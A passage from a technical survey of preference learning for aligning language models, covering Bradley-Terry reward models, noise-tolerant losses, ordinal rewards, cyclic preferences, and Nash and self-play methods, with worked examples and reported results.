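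All the reward models used frozen embeddings from Gemma 2B. A small neural network was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the classifiers were either the same kind of network or gradient-boosted decision trees. Each trained model picked the best of 500 responses to every test prompt and was judged by how much its picks raised the true reward. The experiments varied the number of labels and the way of choosing pairs, and used five random seeds, for a total of more than 12,000 runs.

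Bradley-Terry did better than the classifiers when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong. With more errors, the classifiers did better, and their performance fell less as the error rate rose. The classifiers also did better with every number of labels from 5,000 to 40,000. But the main comparison used the third-noisiest of the six settings, so it doesn't show that classifiers need fewer labels when few labels are wrong.

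The simulated annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with $k$ times the true reward as the reward, so a mismatch between the model and the annotators can't explain why the classifiers did better. The Bradley-Terry network more likely overfitted the incorrect labels, since every run used the same default training settings. Tuning those settings for each noise level might have narrowed the gap. The results also come from small models on frozen embeddings, whereas developers normally train the whole network.

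Later evidence suggests that splitting pairs does little harm, since Higuchi and Suzuki's DDRO did about as well as DPO or better on pairs split this way. *ThoughtProbe* uses the classifier's logits but doesn't compare them with a Bradley-Terry model.

Sun and colleagues also tested comparisons between answers to different prompts. Two samples from one model for the same prompt are often about equally good, so annotators make many mistakes. If rewards for a prompt follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and $k$ is 1, about 67.5% of labels are correct. Pairing answers to different prompts widens the average gap in reward, and in the experiments it produced better reward models, especially when the same-prompt responses were similar. But the annotators were simulated, and people may find it harder to compare a recipe with a proof than to compare two recipes. Standard DPO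 also can't use these pairs, because the offset $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels only when both answers share a prompt.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Another way to deal with wrong labels is to keep the pairs and change the loss. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses losses for which $f(u)+f(-u)$ is a constant $K$ at every margin $u$. One is the sigmoid loss, $1/(1+e^u)$. At a margin of 1 it is 0.27, or 0.73 if the label is reversed, and the two values add up to 1 at every margin.

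Suppose a reward model has an average loss of $L$ on correct labels, and a share $\epsilon$ of the labels is then reversed at random. The average loss becomes

$$(1-\epsilon)L+\epsilon(K-L)=(1-2\epsilon)L+\epsilon K.$$

As long as $\epsilon$ is below one half, the reward model with the lowest loss on the noisy labels also has the lowest loss on the correct ones. With the logistic loss, randomly reversing labels instead adds $\epsilon$ times the average margin to the loss. This penalises large margins, so a different reward model may have the lowest loss.

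Nishimori and colleagues extend the result to one-sided errors, such as those of an annotator who favours GPT-4's answers whatever their quality. The extension holds only if the order of the responses is random. Suppose a dataset always lists GPT-4's answer second, and fair judges would prefer the first answer to some prompt 60% of the time. If the annotator reverses 40% of the judgements for the first answer and none of the others, only 24% of the labels are wrong, but 64% of all the labels favour GPT-4's answer. No choice of loss can then reveal that fair judges preferred the first answer.

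The paper tests reward models on pairs of handwritten digit images, where each image's reward is its digit and the preference labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how often each model gave the larger digit a higher score after training on 10,000 pairs.

| Loss | Symmetric | No labels reversed (%) | 20% reversed (%) | 40% reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | No | 89.8 | 73.9 | 58.3 |
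| Hinge | No | 89.4 | 74.5 | 57.6 |
| Unhinged, $1-u$ | Yes | 77.7 | 74.0 | 61.6 |
| Ramp | Yes | 92.2 | 86.8 | 70.8 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 91.2 | 85.6 | 68.8 |

Symmetry alone doesn't explain these results. The unhinged loss is symmetric, but with 20% of labels reversed it did no better than the logistic loss. The ramp and sigmoid losses are bounded as well as symmetric, so a wrong label can add only a limited amount to the total loss. Boundedness may matter more than symmetry.

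The sigmoid loss also helped language models when Nishimori and colleagues applied it directly to the policy. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback pairs beat the reference answers 63.3% of the time, compared with 60.3% with DPO. With 40% of the labels reversed, it beat them 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.5% with DPO.

### Ratings with a probability for each score

An ordinary reward model outputs one number per response, which has no fixed meaning on its own. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a language model to rate each response from 1 to 9 and uses the probabilities of all nine digits. The predicted chance that the chosen response wins is the chance that its rating exceeds the other's:

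$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{9}p(i\mid x,y_c)\sum_{j<i}p(j\mid x,y_r).$$

If the chosen response is equally likely to get a 6 or an 8 and the rejected one a 5 or a 7, the chance that the chosen response gets the higher rating is 0.75. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this chance. After training, the reward model scores each response by its average rating, which here is 7 for the chosen response and 6 for the rejected one.

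Bradley-Terry is a special case of the continuous version of this model, in which the quality of each response follows a Gumbel distribution of fixed shape. The ordinal model can also represent divided opinion, for instance by assigning high probabilities to ratings of both 2 and 8 for the same response. An optional step uses labels to push the ratings of "good" responses into the range 7–9, "normal" ones into 4–6 and "bad" ones into 1–3.

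The most direct test replaced the ordinal loss with the Bradley-Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lowered benchmark results by 1.1% to 2.1%. Part of this difference may come from how the model outputs its score, because Bradley-Terry reward models normally use an added scoring layer instead of digit tokens. A test on role-play conversations, with a 7-billion-parameter model trained on role-play data and general preference pairs, gave these overall results:

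| Reward model | Overall score (%) |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin term | 67.9 |
| Ordinal | 68.1 |
| Ordinal with quality labels | 70.2 |

The test had only 500 questions, so the 0.2-point difference between the two middle rows means little. The quality labels added 2.1 points, more than the ordinal loss gained over Bradley-Terry with a margin term. The quality labels also made the ratings easier to interpret, since good responses mostly scored between 7 and 9 and bad ones between 1 and 3.

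### When the order is enough

Best-of-N selection depends only on how the reward model ranks the responses, so any strictly increasing function of the reward would select the same one. The ranking is also enough when a reward model just picks the best and worst responses for online DPO, as in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues. Sun and colleagues therefore limit their claim to uses such as sampling-based optimisation, and they tested it only with best-of-N.

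KL-penalised training is different because its optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, which depends on the size of the reward. For three responses with equal reference probabilities and $\beta = 1$, the table gives the optimal policy for two sets of rewards that rank the responses in the same order, and for the classifier's logits from the earlier example.

| Response | Rewards 0, 1, 2 | Rewards 0, 1, 4 | Classifier's logits for 0, 1, 4 |
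|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Best | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

If the true rewards are 0, 1 and 4 but the reward model has learned 0, 1 and 2, the policy's average true reward is 2.91, compared with 1.67 for the reference policy and 3.79 for the optimal policy. This fits a theorem by Nishimori and colleagues, which shows that training on any reward that ranks responses correctly improves on the reference policy unless the true rewards are all equal, but doesn't necessarily produce the optimal policy.

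Changing $\beta$ can't fully correct this problem. It could offset a common factor in all the rewards, since doubling them has the same effect as halving $\beta$. But a lower $\beta$ that suits this prompt would make the policy too extreme on another prompt where the true rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

### Which losses recover the scale

The logistic loss is lowest when the margin equals the log-odds of the judges' preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, those log-odds equal the difference in reward. If 73.1% of judges prefer B to A and 95.3% prefer C to B, the margins are 1 and 3, so the rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 4, up to an added constant. The logistic loss recovers the scale of the rewards because it recovers the preference probabilities, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into rewards.

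The hinge loss recovers neither the preference probabilities nor the scale of the rewards. With unlimited labels and all three pairs equally common, it gives three responses scores of 0, 1 and 2 whether their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2 or 0, 1 and 4. Once a margin reaches 1, stronger agreement among the judges doesn't increase it. KL-penalised training would then produce the same policy in both cases. Symmetric losses tolerate wrong labels, but they don't recover the probabilities either, so they also lose the scale.

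The hinge loss can even give two responses the same score when one is better. Nishimori and colleagues state in another theorem that the best-fitting reward has the right order for a broad class of losses, including the hinge loss, if most judges prefer the better response in every pair. Their proof sketch treats the score difference in each pair as independent of the others, but in a reward model the differences between A and B and between B and C must add up to the difference between A and C. With true rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.3, the hinge loss is lowest at scores of 0, 0 and 1, so the two worst responses tie. The logistic loss avoids this problem when Bradley-Terry holds, because the true reward differences already add up.

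When Bradley-Terry doesn't hold, the logistic loss gets the scale wrong too. If judges follow Thurstone's model with standard Gaussian noise, true differences of 1 and 3 appear as margins of 1.67 and 6.61. If they follow Bradley-Terry but 20% of labels are reversed at random, differences of 1 and 4 appear as 0.57 and 1.32. The order is preserved in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry assumption matters more for the scale than for the order.

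Even when the Bradley-Terry assumption is correct, large reward differences are hard to measure. Judges prefer the better response 98.2% of the time if the gap is 4 and 99.8% if it is 6, so distinguishing the two takes many labels. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a bound for DPO in which the number of labels needed grows with $R^2e^{4R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. Raising $R$ from 1 to 2 multiplies that number by about 218.

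Data on preference strength can supply information that binary labels leave out. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks comparisons within a group by strength and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger margins. When a group has only one comparison, the loss is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. A developer who has absolute scores for individual responses can instead train the reward model on them by regression. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error of individual scores also lowers an upper bound on how often the model misorders pairs.

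Viano and colleagues add the gap between two responses' ratings to DPO. They prove that accurate ratings remove the exponential dependence on the reward range. Their method had a higher average win rate than DPO, IPO or SimPO across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. But Ziegler and colleagues found that people give absolute scores inconsistently. When GPT-4 supplies the ratings, as in UltraFeedback, the scale of the reward depends on how GPT-4 grades.

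## Preferences that no single reward can represent

A reward model can get the size of every reward wrong and still rank responses correctly, as long as a correct ranking exists. Pooled preference labels may not fit any ranking. If judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward model would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible.

### A cycle of three responses

Suppose each of these preferences holds 70% of the time, and the three pairs are equally common in the data. Whatever the rewards, the three margins add up to zero:

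$$(r_A-r_B)+(r_B-r_C)+(r_C-r_A)=0.$$

The loss on each pair alone is lowest at a margin of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85, but the three margins must sum to zero, so they can't all be positive. Because the logistic loss is convex, the total loss is lowest when all three margins are zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives A, B and C the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as guessing, while a model that could predict 70% for each pair would reach 0.611.

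The fit also depends on which pairs the dataset contains. Without any comparisons between A and C, Bradley-Terry fits the remaining labels perfectly, with a margin of 0.85 both for A over B and for B over C. It then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, although C wins 70% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proves that whenever Bradley-Terry can't represent the preferences exactly, the fitted reward changes with how often each response appears in the data.

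DPO has the same problem, because its implicit rewards obey the same equation. With all three pairs in the data, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference policy's odds between the responses. If the data leaves out the comparisons between A and C, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the reference probabilities are equal, the optimal policy produces A more than 99.9% of the time, although judges usually prefer C to A.

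*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can represent a set of preferences if and only if they are transitive (contain no cycles). The Bradley-Terry model requires more. If 60% of judges prefer A to B and 60% prefer B to C, it requires that about 69% prefer A to C.

### Consistent annotators with inconsistent totals

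A cycle doesn't require any annotator to be confused. Social choice theorists, who study how to combine individual preferences, know this as the Condorcet paradox. Three annotators are enough:

| Annotator | Ranking | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, B, C | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | B, C, A | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third | C, A, B | Yes | No | Yes |
| Share who agree | – | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

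If the same consistent annotators judge every pair, the three shares can't average more than two-thirds, because each annotator can agree with at most two of the three preferences. Agreeing with all three would itself be a cycle. When each share is two-thirds, Bradley-Terry still has a loss of 0.693, and the lowest attainable loss is 0.637.

The 70% cycle must therefore come from something else, such as annotators who contradict themselves or a different standard for each pair. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) uses different standards to build artificial cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The paper picks three responses so that A beats B on one quality, B beats C on a second and C beats A on a third.

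### What Bradley-Terry returns when annotators differ

Differences between annotators can distort the fitted reward even when preferences contain no cycle. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that, with unlimited labels on uniformly drawn pairs, a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

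The proof starts from the best fit, where the loss has zero slope with respect to each reward. There, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, apart from a small correction if training penalises large rewards. A higher reward means a higher predicted average win rate, so ranking responses by reward gives the same order as ranking them by actual average win rate.

Suppose 55% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A:

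| Response | Majority prefers it to | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0.550 | 0 |
| B | C | 0.725 | 0.53 |
| C | Neither | 0.225 | −0.99 |

Most annotators prefer A to each alternative, but B gets the highest reward because everyone prefers B to C. The model predicts that 63% of annotators prefer B to A, but only 45% do. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reference model gives each response equal probability, RLHF and DPO would both produce B more than 99% of the time.

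This isn't obviously a mistake, since nobody ranks B last and 45% of annotators rank A last. But as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out, the rule gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 55% claimed to rank B below C, the average win rates would be 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.50 for C, so A, their favourite, would win.

The Borda count also ignores how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from poorer families. Suppose 80% of users come from richer families and lose 1 unit of benefit by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10 units. Mentioning it raises the average benefit by 1.2 units, but 80% of users would label the answer without it as better. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average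 benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited labels. Replacing Bradley-Terry therefore can't solve this problem unless the data include more than comparisons.

### A policy that no other policy beats

If no single reward exists, the training objective has to change. One alternative is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

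where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that judges prefer a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The formula describes a game between two policies, and $\pi^*$ is its Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by switching. Such a policy always exists if the players may choose their responses at random. In the 70% cycle, it writes each response a third of the time. Any single response then wins with probability $(0.5+0.7+0.3)/3=0.5$ against it, whereas a policy that always wrote A would lose to C 70% of the time.

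If a single reward explains the preferences and nothing restricts the policy, always writing the response with the highest reward is also optimal in the game. With restrictions, the policy that maximizes average reward may not be optimal in the game, even under Bradley-Terry. Munos and colleagues give three responses rewards of 0, $\log 9$ and $\log 2$, and require the policy to write the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two gives the highest average reward, 0.73. Always writing the third gives 0.69, but judges prefer it to that mixture 50.5% of the time.

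They also argue that the equilibrium better reflects a divided population. In their example, three groups of annotators each care about a different pair of responses and are indifferent about the others, so the population's overall preferences form a cycle. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the responses 34%, 34% and 32% of the time. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the same response, and a slight change in the groups' sizes can change which one.

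This contrast depends on leaving out the KL penalty. The fitted rewards in this example differ by less than 0.03. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, the RLHF policy would produce the responses about 38%, 29% and 33% of the time, not far from the equilibrium.

### Nash learning and self-play

Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, has two stages, like RLHF. The first trains a language model to read a prompt with two responses and predict which one people prefer. The loss is the negative log of the probability that it gives to the recorded choice. In the second stage, the policy writes a response $y$, an opponent writes $y'$, and the update multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ by

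$$P(y\succ y'\mid x)-\tfrac12-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The main version, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference policy. In practice, it forms this mixture by averaging the two models' next-token logits. If the algorithm can set the probability of every response separately and has the exact win rates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium of the KL-penalised game and the policy after $T$ updates is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the bound falls below 0.1 after about 8,000 updates. The bound applies to the final policy, so developers don't have to store earlier ones.

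On Reddit summaries, with PaLM 2 as the judge, the best Nash-MD policy beat an RLHF policy 59.8% of the time. It was the best of 12 variants, only five of which won more than half their comparisons with RLHF. A policy trained only to beat the starting model did so 94.3% of the time but beat RLHF only 14.8% of the time. Munos and colleagues don't claim their method is superior, because the RLHF policy learned from a different judge.

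In a second approach, the policy competes against itself. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) prove that one policy is enough because the game is the same for both players. Their method, self-play preference optimisation (SPO), samples several responses from the policy and uses each response's win rate against the others as its reward. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then optimise the policy, so SPO doesn't need its own loss function.

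The reward changes as the policy changes. In the 70% cycle, if a policy writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, their win rates against it are 0.50, 0.42 and 0.58. Training therefore makes C more common, which later favors B, and then A. The policy can keep circling this way, so the guarantee is that the average of all the policies over time approaches the equilibrium.

The SPO experiments used simulated control tasks and a small problem with three options. When preferences over the three options were cyclic, SPO came close to the exact equilibrium, while training with a reward model usually settled on one option. These results support the theory but don't show how well SPO works for language models.

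Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, adapted self-play to language models. Their method has almost the same name as SPO and the abbreviation SPPO. In each round, the current policy $\pi_t$ writes several responses to every prompt, and a judge estimates each response's win rate $\hat P$ against the whole group. The policy then trains on the squared loss

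$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\Big(\hat P-\tfrac12\Big)\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ controls the size of the update. With $\eta$ at 1, a response that wins 70% of the time should become $e^{0.2}$ times as likely, an increase of 22%.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average policy after $T$ rounds approaches the equilibrium, with an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. The proof covers a version that calculates the normalising term for each prompt, but the loss above replaces that term with a constant, which can be badly wrong. For example, when $\eta$ is 10 and a policy writes two responses equally often, one of which always beats the other, the loss sets a target for the winner of about 12 times its current probability, although that probability can only double.

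SPPO sets a target for each response's implicit reward, whereas DPO constrains only the difference between the two rewards. With a single pair and $\beta=1/\eta$, the targets are 0.5 for the chosen response and −0.5 for the rejected one. In the earlier worked example, DPO's loss had fallen with rewards of −0.2 and −0.5, but SPPO would still raise the chosen response's probability.

SPPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 28.5% on AlpacaEval 2 starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 38.8% starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues report gains of more than 11 points, and better results than repeated rounds of DPO or IPO on other benchmarks. But these comparisons can't show that cycles in the preferences mattered. SPPO might do better simply because it sets a separate target for each response, which would help even if a single reward explained every label.

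### Vectors in place of scores

A judge that takes two responses as input can give different results depending on which comes first, and shuffling the order during training doesn't fully prevent this. It is also slower than a reward model. Comparing every pair among 25 responses takes 300 evaluations, while a reward model needs only 25, one for each response.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, keep the lower cost by giving each response a vector instead of a single score. In two dimensions, if $y_1$ has the vector $(a_1,b_1)$ and $y_2$ has $(a_2,b_2)$, the predicted preference is

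$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma(a_1b_2-b_1a_2).$$

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the predicted preference doesn't depend on their order. If every $b$ equals 1, the formula reduces to $\sigma(a_1-a_2)$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with $a$ as the reward. Vectors can also represent cycles. Three vectors of length 0.99, spaced 120 degrees apart, reproduce the 70% cycle.

Two dimensions can't represent a cycle among A, B and C if a fourth response beats all three. The vectors for A, B and C have to surround the origin to form a cycle, but they would have to lie on one side of a line through the origin for the fourth response to beat them all. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tested preferences of this kind, and the two-dimensional model failed to learn the cycle. Zhang and colleagues prove that $2k$ dimensions are enough for any preferences among $k$ responses.

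"Beyond Bradley-Terry Models: A General Preference Model for Language Model Alignment" reports that its model predicts cyclic preferences almost perfectly, while Bradley-Terry models do no better than guessing. It also reports that the general model consistently scores higher on RewardBench, and that policies trained with it did better on AlpacaEval 2 than policies trained with Bradley-Terry models.

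### The judge is still a classifier

All these methods still need something to decide which of two responses is better:

| Method | What compares the responses | How the policy learns | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | A language model trained on pairs | Policy gradient | The final policy converges |
| SPO | People or any preference model | Reinforcement learning on win rates | The average policy converges |
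| SPPO | PairRM, a pair classifier with 0.4 billion parameters | Squared loss on each response | The average policy converges, in the exact version |
| General preference model | Vectors learned from pairs | Several methods can use it | Enough dimensions can represent any preferences |

The judge is usually a classifier trained on preference pairs. It can represent preferences that a Bradley-Terry model can't, because its score for a pair needn't be the difference between two rewards. These methods drop the Bradley-Terry assumption but generally bring back the separate model that DPO removed.

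### How often real preferences form cycles

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often language models formed cycles when judging pairs of long answers to questions. The rates were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that picked winners at random would form a cycle in 25% of cases, since two of the eight possible outcomes for three pairs are cycles. The rate for people could be higher or lower than for language models.

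Even a high rate of cycles doesn't show that a single reward is inadequate. If a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly and makes each comparison independently, its verdicts on three responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 will form a cycle 12.7% of the time. That is slightly above Llama-4's rate, although a single reward explains all the judge's preferences. Telling noise from a real cycle requires repeating the comparisons and checking whether each majority stays the same. Presentation order can also create false cycles, which is why *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) varied it when testing Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2.

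*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) offers another explanation. A language model's choices may come from several internally consistent rankings, and pooling them can produce a cycle, just as pooling different annotators' preferences can. If so, identifying the separate rankings may be more useful than fitting the cycle.

The evidence that these methods work better in practice is therefore suggestive at most. The comparisons of Nash-MD with RLHF and of SPPO with DPO changed the judge or the loss. The general preference model's better result on AlpacaEval 2 doesn't show that cycles were the reason, and the clearest successes on cycles use artificial data. A better test would be to train a Bradley-Terry model and a general preference model on the same pairs, use the same optimiser for both policies, and check whether the difference between the policies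 grows with the share of repeatable cycles.

### The case for a single reward

If most cycles are noise, forcing the preferences into a single ranking helps by averaging out errors. In Swamy and colleagues' tests of SPO with randomly reversed labels, the version with a reward model did noticeably better on some tasks and about equally well on others. SPO had no learned model to average out the noise. A scalar reward also lets a system score one response on its own and gives best-of-N selection a clear winner, which a cycle does not have.

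The equilibrium isn't necessarily fairer either. In the example with 55% and 45% of annotators, the equilibrium policy always writes A, which 45% rank last, while the Borda count picks the compromise. For the admissions chatbot, the equilibrium policy would never mention the grant, because 80% of users prefer an answer without it. When the equilibrium policy mixes responses, it chooses among them at random, so a user may still get the answer that suits someone else.

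Developers can give a reward model the reason annotators disagree if it was recorded, and if it wasn't, the model can still estimate how much they disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this estimation on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some labels are based on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both ranked the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training. Another model, which predicted a range of possible rewards for each response and ranked responses by the low end, did so for 13.4% of those prompts. Its accuracy on helpfulness was only slightly lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.
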